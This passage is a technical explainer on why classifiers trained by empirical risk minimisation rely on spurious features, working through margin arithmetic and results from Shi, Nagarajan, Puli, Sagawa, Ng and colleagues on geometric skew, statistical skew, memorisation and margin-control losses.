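With a strong penalty, the weights are proportional to the mean of each z_j, so α/β = 1/(2γ). Setting the weights to ½ and γ, the invariant features add r/4 to the mean test margin and the spurious features subtract (d − r)γ². The mean test margin is therefore proportional to

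r/4 − (d − r)γ².

It is zero when there are 1/(4γ²) spurious features for each invariant one. This ratio is about 1.6 at γ = 0.4, 25 at γ = 0.1 and 100 at γ = 0.05.

Accuracy also depends on how much the margin varies. With the same weights, its variance is r/48 + (d − r)γ²(⅓ − γ²). For r = 100 and 200 spurious features with γ = 0.4, the mean is −7 and the standard deviation is 2.76. If we treat the margin as normally distributed, which is reasonable for a sum of many independent terms, it is positive 0.6% of the time. The table gives the result for other numbers of spurious features.

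| Spurious features | Share of mean training score from them | Mean test margin | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 9 | nearly 100% |
| 156 | 50% | 0 | about 50% |
| 200 | 56% | −7 | 0.6% |
| 700 | 82% | −87 | about 0 |

In-distribution accuracy is practically 100% in every row, and each spurious feature has 80% of the weight of an invariant one. A classifier with 100 spurious features relies on all of them and still gets nearly every test example right, so spreading the weight is not enough to cause failure. The classifier starts to fail when the spurious features together supply more than half of the mean training score, because reversing them then makes the mean score negative.

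In this example, the theorem applies only above 625 spurious features, four times the number at which accuracy falls below 50%. Replacing 1/(2γ) with 3/(4γ) moves the break-even point from 156 to 234, and the rest of the gap comes from the margin of safety required for the Hoeffding step to reach exp(−r/10). The lower limit on γ is also needed only for the proof. With r = 100 and γ = 0.1, which the theorem excludes, 5,000 spurious features would still bring the accuracy close to zero.

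The change from success to failure is this abrupt only because r is large. At a fixed ratio of invariant to spurious features, the mean margin is proportional to the number of features, but its standard deviation is proportional only to the square root of that number. With 4 invariant and 8 spurious features, the same ratio as 100 and 200, the accuracy is about 31% instead of 0.6%.

Shi and colleagues also ran a simulation with one invariant and one spurious feature and γ = 0.2. A linear network without nuclear norm regularisation was nearly perfect on data like its training data and 76% accurate after the reversal. Equal weights on the two features would have given 65% accuracy, so one weak spurious feature could have taken this classifier below chance only if it received more weight than the invariant one.

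The same comparison of squared means applies to the model of Tsipras and colleagues. When p is 0.95, the strong feature has a mean of 0.9 and so contributes 0.81. The d weak features together subtract dη², which is 16 when η = 4/√d.

### What happens as the penalty disappears

With unlimited data, the classifier would stop relying on the spurious features if λ tended to zero. For any fixed positive β/α, a small fraction of training examples has a negative margin, because the invariant features can all be close to zero on the same example while most of the spurious ones are negative. These margins scale with the weights, so the loss on these examples grows without limit as the weights grow.

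If β is zero, every training margin is positive, and the loss tends to zero as α grows. As in the previous section, the minimum of the penalised objective therefore tends to zero as λ does, which requires the weights to grow without limit. The objective can't tend to zero if the ratio of the weights stays fixed, so β/α must tend to zero and the test accuracy to 100%. Lemma 1 therefore can't hold for every λ, because its upper bound on α/β fails when λ is small enough.

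The penalty is therefore essential to the theorem, but the amount needed can be absurdly small. The next table solves the zero-gradient equations for r = 100, γ = 0.4 and 625 spurious features. (When λ is tiny, we can replace 1/(1 + e^m) by e^(−m), whose average is a product of simple integrals because the features are independent.)

| λ | α | β | α/β | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 1.25 | about 0 |
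| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.101 | 0.080 | 1.27 | about 0 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.7 | about 0 |
| 10⁻¹⁹⁰ | 7.9 | 1.57 | 5.0 | 55% |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 95 | 1.66 | 57 | about 100% |

The ratio stays close to its strong-penalty value of 1.25 even at λ = 10⁻¹⁰, and accuracy doesn't recover until λ is around 10⁻¹⁹⁰, far below the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent (about 10⁻⁴⁵). This classifier therefore fails at every λ that anyone would use in practice.

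The recovery is slow because few examples push against the spurious features. Once α is large, nearly all the loss comes from examples on which every invariant feature is within roughly 1/α of zero, and their share of the data is proportional to α^(−r). Balancing a loss of that size against a penalty proportional to λα² makes α grow like λ^(−1/(r+2)), while β settles at a finite value, as the background weight did in the cow example. Doubling α then requires dividing λ by 2^(r+2), which is 8 with one invariant feature and about 5 × 10³⁰ with 100.

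A real training set would contain none of these extremely rare examples, so we can't use this argument to predict what an unpenalised classifier does with a finite sample.

### Which assumptions does the collapse need?

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that independent features and uniform distributions are strong assumptions, and that their analysis doesn't fully explain models trained on real, non-linear data. The strong-penalty formula lets us relax the assumptions one at a time. If spurious feature j has mean γ_j in training and −γ′_j at test, the mean test margin is proportional to

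r/4 − Σ γ_j γ′_j.

The proof assumes that every spurious feature has the same strength γ so that it can swap them, but the classifier can also fail when the strengths differ. If each correlation fully reverses, the sum in the formula is the sum of the squared strengths, so unequal strengths reduce test accuracy more than equal ones with the same average. With 250 spurious features and r = 100, test accuracy is about 82% if every feature has γ = 0.3, and about 50% if half have γ = 0.2 and half have γ = 0.4.

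Feature scale matters in the same way. Doubling every spurious feature doubles its training and test means, which quadruples its effect on the margin, so a quarter as many spurious features are enough to make the classifier fail.

Correlations between the spurious features leave the strong-penalty weights and the mean margin unchanged, but they make the margin vary more. In the extreme case, all 625 spurious features are copies of one another, as if 625 pixels showed the same patch of grass. The copies favour the correct class in 10% of test examples. In another 9%, they favour the wrong class but are too close to zero to outweigh the invariant features. Accuracy is therefore about 19%, compared with almost zero when the spurious features are independent.

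However many copies there are, accuracy can't fall below ½ − γ, the share of test examples on which the copied feature is still right. At γ = 0.05 that is 45%, barely below chance. Independent features do worse because their errors cancel in training. This makes the pooled feature nearly perfect there, so it is nearly always wrong after the reversal. Accuracy can collapse even without complete independence. If the 625 features formed 25 independent groups of 25 copies, it would still be well under 1%.

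The collapse below chance depends most on the assumption that the spurious features reverse simultaneously. Suppose that a fraction q of equally strong spurious features reverse and the rest keep their training correlation. The mean margin is negative only if q > ½ + r/[8(d − r)γ²], so more than half of the spurious features must reverse, however many there are. In the example with γ = 0.4, at least 62% must reverse if there are 700 spurious features, and at least 90% if there are 200.

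If the correlations merely vanish, every γ′_j is zero and the mean margin stays at r/4, so the spurious features only add noise. With 700 of them, accuracy remains above 99.9%, and with 10,000 it is about 86%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses a test of this kind, in which the invariant and spurious features are independent of each other. Relying on a spurious feature still increases the error in such a test, but this model gives no reason to expect accuracy below chance.

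In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove a later theorem with weaker assumptions about the classifier. It applies to any linear classifier that puts weight on k "nuisance" features, which the label doesn't depend on. The test data differ from the training data by a random shift in those features, independent across features. The strengths need not be equal, and individual features may shift in the classifier's favour, as long as the shift lowers the score on balance.

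Let τ and M be the smallest and largest absolute weights on the nuisance features, and let C be the highest positive score that the classifier gives. Let a be the average fall in the score per unit of absolute weight, and let σ measure how much the shift varies. If C is no more than τak, the shift turns any given positive score negative with probability at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τa − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

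With the other quantities fixed, Γ grows roughly in proportion to k, so the error approaches 100% as the number of nuisance weights increases. Unlike the reversal that Shi and colleagues study, this shift doesn't depend on the label. If it lowers every score, the classifier misclassifies the positive class but still classifies the negative class correctly, so overall accuracy would fall to about 50% with two classes of equal size. Accuracy can drop far below chance across both classes only if the shift pushes each class towards the other.

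An attacker reverses all the spurious features at once, so simultaneous reversal is a natural assumption in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The assumption is harder to justify for changes that nobody designed. If the spurious features have a common cause, such as a country where cows graze on different ground, many may change together, but then they are unlikely to be independent.

Common benchmarks offer little evidence either way. *Spawrious* (2023) reports that the test set of one widely used satellite image dataset contains pictures taken several years after the training ones, but does not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data. The paper also notes that the waterbird and blond-hair benchmarks have no unseen test environment.

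Accuracy has fallen sharply in experiments that deliberately reverse a spurious correlation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that ERM did worse than chance on clinical data when a spurious correlation was extremely strong in training and reversed at test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that standard methods did well on coloured digits when the colours kept their training correlation, but badly when it was reversed. Adding an environment with reversed colours brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical one. That fits the formula, because reversed examples lower γ_j and therefore the weight on colour. However, both experiments reverse one strong correlation, so they don't test whether hundreds of weak ones would reverse together.

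## Why does a maximum-margin classifier use a spurious feature it does not need?

In the cow and camel example, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, so the example can't explain why trained classifiers fail. Nagarajan and colleagues start from a general version of this puzzle. In their data set, the invariant feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature equals B·y with probability p and −B·y otherwise, so the examples lie on the four points {−1, +1} × {−B, +B}. The maximum-margin weights (w_inv, w_sp) are again (1, 0) for any B, even if the spurious feature has the opposite sign to the label in only one example in a million.

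Real images give a different result. Nagarajan and colleagues divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and converted each image into 50,000 random non-linear features, which made the classes linearly separable. They then added one spurious feature with a value of +100 or −100, about a tenth of the length of the image's feature vector. In the test data, this feature never matched the label. As the share of training examples in which it matched the label rose from 50% to 100%, the maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily. The same happened with two classes of small colour photographs.

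### What makes a task easy

To find the cause, Nagarajan and colleagues define a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks with five constraints. Each constraint excludes a simpler reason for failure.

| Constraint | Failure that it rules out |
|---|---|
| The invariant features determine the label in every environment | The spurious feature adds information that the invariant ones lack |
| The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment | Test examples lie closer to the true boundary than the training examples did |
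| Given the label, invariant and spurious features are independent | The two combine in a regular pattern that holds only in training |
| There is one spurious feature, with two values in training | Many weak spurious features add up to a strong one |
| Invariant and spurious features are separate inputs | One input mixes the two |

The noisy invariant feature in the first section breaks the first constraint. The second is broken if the true boundary is at −0.5 but every training example has an invariant feature of 2y or 3y. The maximum-margin boundary is then at zero, so a positive test example at −0.4 gets the wrong label. The third is broken if the two features always add up to y in training. Weights of (1, 1) then give every example a margin of exactly 1. If the invariant feature is sometimes close to zero, using it alone to give every example a margin of at least 1 takes a longer weight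 vector.

To see why the inputs must be separate, let the first be x_inv = y and the second x_inv + x_sp, with x_sp equal to ±0.5. The second input always has the same sign as y, and the maximum-margin weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The classifier therefore responds to x_sp even if x_sp is uncorrelated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues reproduced this with a neural network by adding a line to one colour channel of every training photograph, whatever its class. Making the line brighter in the test data lowered accuracy by at least 27%. When they removed the photograph from that channel and left only the line, changing the brightness did not lower accuracy.

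The fourth constraint excludes the many weak features of the previous section. Without it, the maximum-margin classifier can fail too. Suppose one invariant feature equals y, and each of D independent spurious features equals y with probability above ½ + c/2 and −y otherwise. Once D is large enough for the sum of the spurious features to separate the training data, their combined weight vector is at least c√D/2 times as long as the invariant weight. This lower bound is 5 for 10,000 spurious features that each agree with the label 55% of the time.

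Nagarajan and colleagues also tried this on digits, with a second image channel in which each pixel agreed with the label 55% of the time in one training environment and 60% in the other. A neural network's accuracy dropped to zero in a test where every pixel in that channel disagreed with the label, which is a much harsher change than a reversal to 45% or 40% agreement.

### Geometric skew

All five constraints hold for the digits with one spurious feature, so something else must cause that failure. In the four-point data, the invariant feature is equally large on every example, so a weight of 1 separates any number of examples. In real data, some examples lie closer to the boundary and need larger weights to reach a margin of 1. Each new example adds a condition, so the required norm cannot fall as the training set grows, and in the digit and photograph data it kept rising. Nagarajan and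 colleagues take this rise as given, though they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 using only the invariant features. Let w_min be the shortest that does so for the minority group alone. Because the minority group is small, ‖w_min‖ can be much lower than ‖w_all‖. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap geometric skew, and we can measure it by the ratio

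ρ = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖.

With B = 1, one way to separate the data is to use w_all. Another is to set w_sp to 1 and the invariant weights to 2w_min. The spurious feature then gives every majority example a margin of 1. It takes 1 away from every minority example, but the invariant features supply at least 2 there, so the margin is still at least 1. The squared norm of this second classifier is 1 + 4‖w_min‖², which is less than ‖w_all‖² if the skew is strong. (The full theorem also requires w_min to put no majority example on the wrong side of the boundary. In the digit and photograph data, this hardly changed the norm.)

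Their first theorem bounds the weight that the maximum-margin classifier gives the spurious feature. In its simplified form, for B = 1, it reads

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/ρ − 1.

For the lower bound, suppose w_sp is below 1. The invariant features must then supply a margin of at least 1 − w_sp on every majority example, and the proof shows that the classifier's norm is at least about (1 − w_sp)‖w_all‖. That norm can't exceed the second classifier's, which is roughly 2‖w_min‖ when the weights are large. So 1 − w_sp is at most about 2ρ, a stronger bound than the simplified theorem gives. For the upper bound, a positive w_sp reduces every minority margin, and the invariant features must make up the loss. The classifier's norm must therefore be at least (1 + w_sp)‖w_min‖, and it can't exceed ‖w_all‖.

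If ρ is 0.04, w_sp is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature changes its contribution from +0.6 to −0.6, so the margin of a majority example falls from 1 to −0.2 or less. With the stronger bound from the proof, w_sp is about 0.92 or more and the margin falls to about −0.84 or less. The upper bound of 24 is too loose to be informative here, but it is useful when ρ is close to 1. In the four-point data, ρ is exactly 1 because the minority requires the same weight as the whole set. The upper bound is then zero, which explains why that classifier does not use the spurious feature.

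A classifier can have a negative margin on the hardest examples and still get most predictions right. Suppose there is one invariant feature, and the label times this feature has a minimum of 0.1 in the majority group and 0.5 in the minority group. Then ‖w_all‖ is 10, ‖w_min‖ is 2 and ρ is 0.2. The maximum-margin weights are 3.33 on the invariant feature and 0.67 on the spurious one, with a norm of 3.4 instead of 10. After a reversal, the classifier is wrong only when the label times the invariant feature is below 0.2. If that product were uniform between 0 and 1 in the test data, accuracy would be 80%.

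Accuracy dropped more in an experiment on survey data. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict obesity from 20 features, including height, weight and habits. Public transport use was almost uncorrelated with the label in the original data, and a maximum-margin classifier trained on that data classified every test example correctly. They then selected 581 training examples in which public transport use agreed with the label and 10 in which it did not. The feature's share of the length of the weight vector rose from 0.008 to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% on those where it disagreed.

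Geometric skew can also arise when no visible property correlates with the label. In a cats-and-dogs task, nearly all the training photographs had a blue tint and about 20 of 18,000 had a green one, regardless of the animal. A neural network lost at least 20% accuracy when all the test photographs were green. Nagarajan and colleagues explain this through the difference between the two colour channels. In a blue photograph, the difference is a positive copy of the picture, which can help identify the animal, but in a green one the copy is negative. With so few green photographs in training, a classifier can use the difference and fit the exceptions separately without needing large weights. The drop in accuracy was smaller when 10% of the training photographs were green.

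One suggested remedy is to multiply the minority margins by a constant c below 1 before maximising the smallest margin. This makes the minority harder to fit, but it requires knowing which examples are in the minority. The choice of c also matters. In the example with one invariant feature, c = 0.2 removes all the weight from the spurious feature, whereas c = 0.1 gives it a weight of −0.83, so the classifier relies on the opposite correlation.

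### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can rely on the spurious feature even when the maximum-margin classifier doesn't. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause statistical skew. At the start of training, every example has about the same influence, so the first step follows the same mean-difference direction as a classifier trained with a very strong ℓ2 penalty. In the four-point data, this direction is (1, (2p − 1)B).

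For B = 1, we can follow the rest of training exactly. With the exponential loss e^(−m), weights that start at zero and very small steps, the margins after training time t are

majority: ln(1 + 2pt)  
minority: ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The invariant weight is half the sum of these margins, and the spurious weight is half their difference. The table gives the ratio of spurious to invariant weight.

| Training time t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
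|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

As in the cow example, the spurious weight itself keeps rising towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), so after long training the ratio is close to ln(p/(1 − p))/(2 ln t).

The second theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues extends this to any easy-to-learn task in which the invariant features have the same distribution in the majority and minority training groups. It bounds the spurious feature's contribution to the score, B·w_sp, divided by the contribution of the invariant features. Up to constant factors, the ratio lies between

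ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t  and  ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

Both bounds are zero at p = ½ and increase with p, so the effect of a stronger correlation takes longer to fade. The proof again assumes the exponential loss, very small steps and weights that start at zero.

Statistical skew needn't cause errors. In the exact solution, both margins are positive at all times, so the classifier gets all four points right however their proportions change at test. It makes mistakes only if the spurious feature also becomes larger in the test data. At p = 0.9 and t = 1,000, for example, the feature would have to be more than about six times as large. With a larger B in training, early classifiers can misclassify the minority. After the first step, the minority margin is proportional to 1 − (2p − 1)B², which at p = 0.9 is negative for any B above 1.12.

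To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with a spurious channel that agreed with the label and one with a channel that disagreed. The two groups in this set of 60,000 images were the same size and equally hard to fit. They then added nine more copies of each image whose channel agreed with the label, which made that group the majority by 10 to 1 in a set of 330,000 images. Duplicates add no new conditions on the margins, so they leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. The network trained on the larger set was nevertheless more vulnerable than one trained on the balanced set when the spurious channel changed in scale or correlation.

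If both networks made the same number of passes through their data, the one trained on the duplicated set took more than five times as many steps. According to the linear theory, extra steps should have reduced its reliance on the spurious channel, so the difference in training length doesn't explain the result.

A similar experiment used 5,000 photographs in ten classes, with a coloured line as the spurious feature. The balanced set had 50,000 images. The duplicated set had 455,000, with about nine majority images for every minority image. Duplication again made the network less robust, but the network trained on the balanced set wasn't fully robust either. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that other causes also make neural networks less robust.

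In the obesity data, they trained a linear classifier on two sets of 500 examples. The majority made up 75% of one set and 85% of the other, but both sets contained equal numbers of distinct majority and minority examples. The weight on public transport fell very slowly towards its final value near zero, even over 10,000 passes through the data, and it fell more slowly in the set with the larger majority.

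If the minority examples are known, oversampling them until the two groups are the same size sets p to ½ and removes statistical skew. Oversampling doesn't reduce geometric skew, for the same reason that duplicating examples doesn't create it.

### Noise that lets the classifier memorise the minority

Puli and colleagues add noise to the four-point data and prove that the spurious feature can then contribute more to the score than the invariant one. Each input has a spurious feature, which equals By with probability p and −By otherwise; an invariant feature, which equals the label y; and d − 2 noise features drawn from a standard normal distribution. A linear classifier can therefore always be perfect by using the invariant feature alone.

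In their experiment, B was 10, d was 300 and the training set had 1,000 examples. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. A linear classifier with the logistic loss classified every training example correctly and reached a training loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the data. Over the first 10,000 passes, it reached about 90% accuracy on the majority group and 30% on the minority group. It had learned the spurious feature for the majority and memorised the noise in the minority training examples.

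The noise features allow this memorisation with only a small increase in the squared norm of the weights. Suppose there are k minority examples, and the noise weights are g times the sum of their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A noise vector's squared length is about d, so each minority margin rises by about gd. Each majority margin changes by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation g√(kd). The squared norm of the noise weights is about g²kd, so raising every minority margin by an amount e adds about e²k/d to the squared norm, which is small when there are many features and few minority examples.

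We can use this to estimate when the spurious feature dominates. Let it contribute a to each majority margin and −a to each minority margin, and let the invariant feature contribute 1 − a to both. Majority margins are then 1, and the noise must add 2a to each minority margin to bring it to 1 as well. The total squared norm is about

a²/B² + (1 − a)² + 4a²k/d,

and it is lowest when

a/(1 − a) = 1/(1/B² + 4k/d).

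The spurious feature therefore contributes more than the invariant one if 1/B² + 4k/d is below 1. With B = 10, d = 300 and k = 10 minority examples, the sum is about 0.14, so the spurious feature dominates. This estimate overstates how useful noise is because it ignores the random changes to the majority margins.

The theorem takes those changes into account. For n training examples, of which k are in the minority, it says that B·w_sp > w_inv with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) if

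- n exceeds some constant N₀, and k is below n/10;
- d is at least C₁k log(3n);
- B is greater than C₂√(d/k).

The first condition on k requires a strong spurious correlation, and the condition on d requires enough noise features to fit the minority without misclassifying the majority. When B·w_sp > w_inv, the mean margin of new minority examples is negative, so accuracy on that group is at most 50%. The theorem does not guarantee that overall accuracy is below chance, because it could reach 55% if 90% of the test examples are in the minority and the rest are all classified correctly.

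A corollary covers training sets with more examples than features (d < n), where overparameterisation, a common explanation for reliance on spurious features, doesn't apply. But the number of minority examples, k, must then be below n/(C₁ log(3n)), and the probability bounds in the paper's appendix suggest that C₁ is in the thousands. With C₁ = 4,000 and a million training examples, at most 16 could be in the minority. If the minority is a fixed share of the data, the theorem requires more features than examples once n is large enough.

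The experiment falls outside these conditions. It had about 100 minority examples, so k log(3n) is about 800, while d is only 300. In the rough estimate above, 1/B² + 4k/d is 1.34, which suggests that the exact maximum-margin classifier for those data would rely more on the invariant feature. Unfinished training therefore probably caused at least part of the observed failure. After the first gradient step, the spurious feature contributes 80 times as much to the score as the invariant feature, because its scale of 10 increases both its weight and the effect of each unit of weight. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of margin maximisation from that of statistical skew, although Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to margin maximisation alone.

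### Losses that favour uniform margins

The maximum-margin classifier can have much larger margins on some examples than on others. Puli and colleagues propose making all the margins equal. In their model, a classifier that uses only the invariant feature gives every example the same margin. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature tends to have larger margins in the majority group.

They prove that with fewer features than examples, the only linear classifier that gives every training example a margin of exactly b puts weight b on the invariant feature and zero on everything else. This classifier satisfies all n margin equations, and n equations in d unknowns have at most one solution unless the features are linearly dependent. The training set must include at least one minority example, because otherwise the spurious feature is a multiple of the invariant one. With more features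 than examples, many classifiers give every example the same margin, and some of them use the spurious feature.

To train such a classifier, Puli and colleagues use losses that fall as a margin grows to some target and rise beyond it. They call the approach margin control, or MARG-CTRL, and test four versions:

- **σ-damp** multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, then applies the logistic loss. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T, where T is a setting. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the margin after damping.)
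- **σ-stitch** is the logistic loss up to a margin of u. Beyond u, it treats a margin of u + s like one of u − s.
- **Marg-log** adds λ log(1 + f²) to the logistic loss, where f is the score.
- **Spectral decoupling**, an earlier method with a different rationale, adds λf².

The last two penalise large scores rather than large weights, so they constrain features with large values, which the ℓ2 penalty barely affects.

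In the linear experiment, σ-damp gave almost perfect test accuracy and similar losses in the two training groups. When the experiment used a neural network, test accuracy was worse than chance with ordinary training and reached 100% with margin control.

In 2023, Puli and colleagues also tested the losses on the blond-hair and waterbird benchmarks and on a task of recognising toxic comments, where mentions of demographic groups are the spurious features. They compared the losses with two methods that first train an ordinary model to predict which examples are in the minority. Just Train Twice then gives those examples more weight, and Correct-n-Contrast trains the network to represent examples of the same class similarly. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Groups known" means the researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop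 training, and "unknown" means they used only class labels.

| Method | Hair, groups known | Hair, unknown | Birds, groups known | Birds, unknown | Comments, groups known | Comments, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
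| Margin control (range of four) | 79.4–82.8 | 70.3–76.7 | 75.9–80.5 | 74.5–78.7 | 67.8–69.9 | 65.6–67.8 |

All four losses beat ERM in every column. Their advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest when groups are unknown. This is also the more realistic case, because someone must identify a spurious feature before labelling groups by it. But each figure averages only two training runs, and the ERM result for hair with groups known has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, about as large as the improvement. The networks also had more parameters than training examples, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to them.

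Some of ERM's weakness may be due to tuning. On the hair task, its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the strength of the ℓ2 penalty. The best model came from the 13th pass through the data, when the losses in the two groups were similar. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and a strong penalty stop the margins from growing, and so have an effect similar to margin control. The loss curves fit this explanation, but it is based on existing runs and was not tested by changing the margins alone.

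### How noise, dimension and feature scale separate the explanations

Geometric skew requires only that the invariant features can separate the minority with a smaller weight norm than the whole training set. It can arise with a single invariant feature and no noise. Statistical skew requires unequal group sizes and a finite training time. The result of Puli and colleagues requires a spurious feature on a large enough scale and enough noise features relative to the size of the minority.

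Puli and colleagues object that Nagarajan and colleagues show only that the spurious feature gets some weight, which can leave test accuracy at 100%, and do not separate reliance on the invariant feature from reliance on noise. The objection is fair, as the example with 80% accuracy after reversal shows. But the two explanations overlap, because the noise makes the minority easy to fit if we count it among the features available for fitting. In Puli and colleagues' model, ρ is then roughly √(k/(k + d)). With 300 features, that is about 0.18 for 10 minority examples and 0.5 for 100.

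Rescaling the spurious feature affects the three mechanisms differently. In the geometric example with one invariant feature, the spurious feature contributes 0.67 to the majority margin at any scale B above about 0.14, because its weight shrinks as B grows. Below that, the contribution falls to 0.2 at B = 0.05 and 0.01 at B = 0.01. Making the spurious feature very small would therefore remove the effect, but putting it on the same scale as the invariant feature would not.

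With statistical skew, the spurious feature's contribution in the four-point data tends to ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) for any feature scale B. The scale affects only how quickly training approaches this limit, so a small spurious feature does less harm if training stops early.

The model with noise is the most sensitive to scale. At B = 1, where the spurious and invariant features have the same size, the sum 1/B² + 4k/d is always above 1, and the rough estimate of the spurious contribution is just below half even when the minority is tiny. Standardising the inputs would therefore keep the spurious feature from dominating but would not remove it. At B = 0.1 its contribution would be at most about 1%, but shrinking the feature that far requires knowing that it is spurious. In images, each pixel can mix object and background, so rescaling individual inputs cannot separate the two.

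## How do the numbers of features and training examples affect the failure?

In Puli and colleagues' model, a classifier could memorise minority examples by using features unrelated to the label. Such noise features can do harm even when the data contain no spurious feature.

### Irrelevant features and rotation

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied how many training examples logistic regression needs when only a few of its d features matter. With an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, a number that grows like log d is enough. With an ℓ2 penalty, the worst case requires a number proportional to d. Increasing the features from a thousand to a million therefore doubles the number of examples for ℓ1, but multiplies the worst-case number for ℓ2 by a thousand.

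The ℓ2 result follows from rotational symmetry. If we rotate all the inputs and the weight vector together, every score w·x stays the same, and so does the ℓ2 norm of w. The penalised loss is therefore unchanged, and a classifier trained on the rotated data makes the same predictions. Rotation can change the ℓ1 norm, however. For example, rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the ℓ1 norm from 1 to 1.41.

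Ng combines this rotational symmetry with a classical lower bound. For any learning algorithm, there is an input distribution and a linear rule that the algorithm can't reliably learn to within error ε from fewer than about d/ε examples, where d is the number of features. Ng rotates that problem until the rule's weight vector lies along the first axis, so that the label depends only on the first feature. A rotationally symmetric algorithm still needs as many examples as before. The argument also covers support vector machines, unpenalised logistic regression and neural networks whose random starting weights favour no direction.

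This proves that a hard problem exists, but its other d − 1 features need not be independent noise. Ng's experiments test the case where they are. The inputs were normally distributed, and one feature determined the label, apart from some randomness near the boundary. Ng used 30 of the 100 examples to choose the penalty strength. The error stayed low with an ℓ1 penalty, even with 1,000 features, but with an ℓ2 penalty it rose quickly towards 50% as the number of features grew.

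We can estimate the ℓ2 error with the strong-penalty formula, in which each weight is proportional to the mean of the label times the feature. This mean is about 0.8 for the relevant feature. With 70 training examples, the mean for each irrelevant feature is typically about 0.12 above or below zero by chance, and the means of all 999 irrelevant features form a vector of length 3.8. The score then has the opposite sign to the relevant feature on about 43% of new examples, compared with 14% when there are only 10 features in total. The error depends on the ratio of features to examples, so the number of examples must grow in proportion to d to keep the error constant.

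On their own, noise features lower in-distribution and OOD accuracy equally, and they can bring both down to chance but not below it.

### Memorising the minority

The model used by Sagawa and colleagues has one invariant feature, normally distributed with mean equal to the label y, and one spurious feature, with mean y in the majority group and −y in the minority group. It also has N noise features, scaled so that the length of the noise vector is about the same for every example, however large N is. When N is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. The classifier can then use one example's noise vector to raise that example's margin with almost no effect on the others.

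Each such correction lengthens the weight vector. If the noise vectors have length 1, raising one margin by e adds e² to the squared norm. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, so it relies on whichever features require the least memorisation.

Suppose the majority makes up 90% of the data, the spurious feature has no noise and the invariant feature has a variance of 1. A classifier that ignores the invariant feature does best with a weight of 0.8 on the spurious one. It must add 0.2 to each majority margin and 1.8 to each minority margin, and the penalty for these additions is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36 per training example. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature must correct every example, in both groups, on which the invariant feature is small or has the wrong sign. Its penalty is at least 0.46 per training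 example.

Using both features gives a lower penalty than using either alone, about 0.22, with weights of 0.56 on the invariant feature and 0.68 on the spurious one. The memorised corrections don't help on new examples, so new minority examples have a mean margin of 0.56 − 0.68 = −0.12, and the classifier gets 58% of them wrong. The same calculation gives the following errors for other majority shares.

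| Majority share of training data | Error on new minority examples |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 95% | 79% |
| 99% | nearly 100% |

The lowest possible error using the invariant feature alone is 16%. The calculation assumes thousands of examples and far more noise features than examples, but its result is close to that of a simulation by Sagawa and colleagues with 3,000 examples, a 90% majority and similar noise levels. The worst-group error in their largest models levelled off at around 55%.

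The noise in the invariant feature matters as much as the majority share. With a 90% majority share, halving the noise's standard deviation reduces the minority error from 58% to about 7%. Without noise, a weight of 1 on the invariant feature would separate the data, and the classifier would not need to memorise any examples. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their account depends on the spurious feature being less noisy than the invariant one, which may not be true of real data. In the model of Puli and colleagues, the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly, but the classifier still relies on the spurious feature because that feature has a larger scale.

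Sagawa and colleagues make the comparison of norms rigorous in a theorem. A separating classifier that ignores the invariant feature can have a squared norm that grows only with the number of minority examples, whereas one that ignores the spurious feature needs a squared norm proportional to the size of the whole training set. This resembles geometric skew, where fitting the minority also takes a smaller norm than fitting the full data. Sagawa and colleagues then extend the comparison to classifiers that use both features and prove that the worst-group error is at least two thirds.

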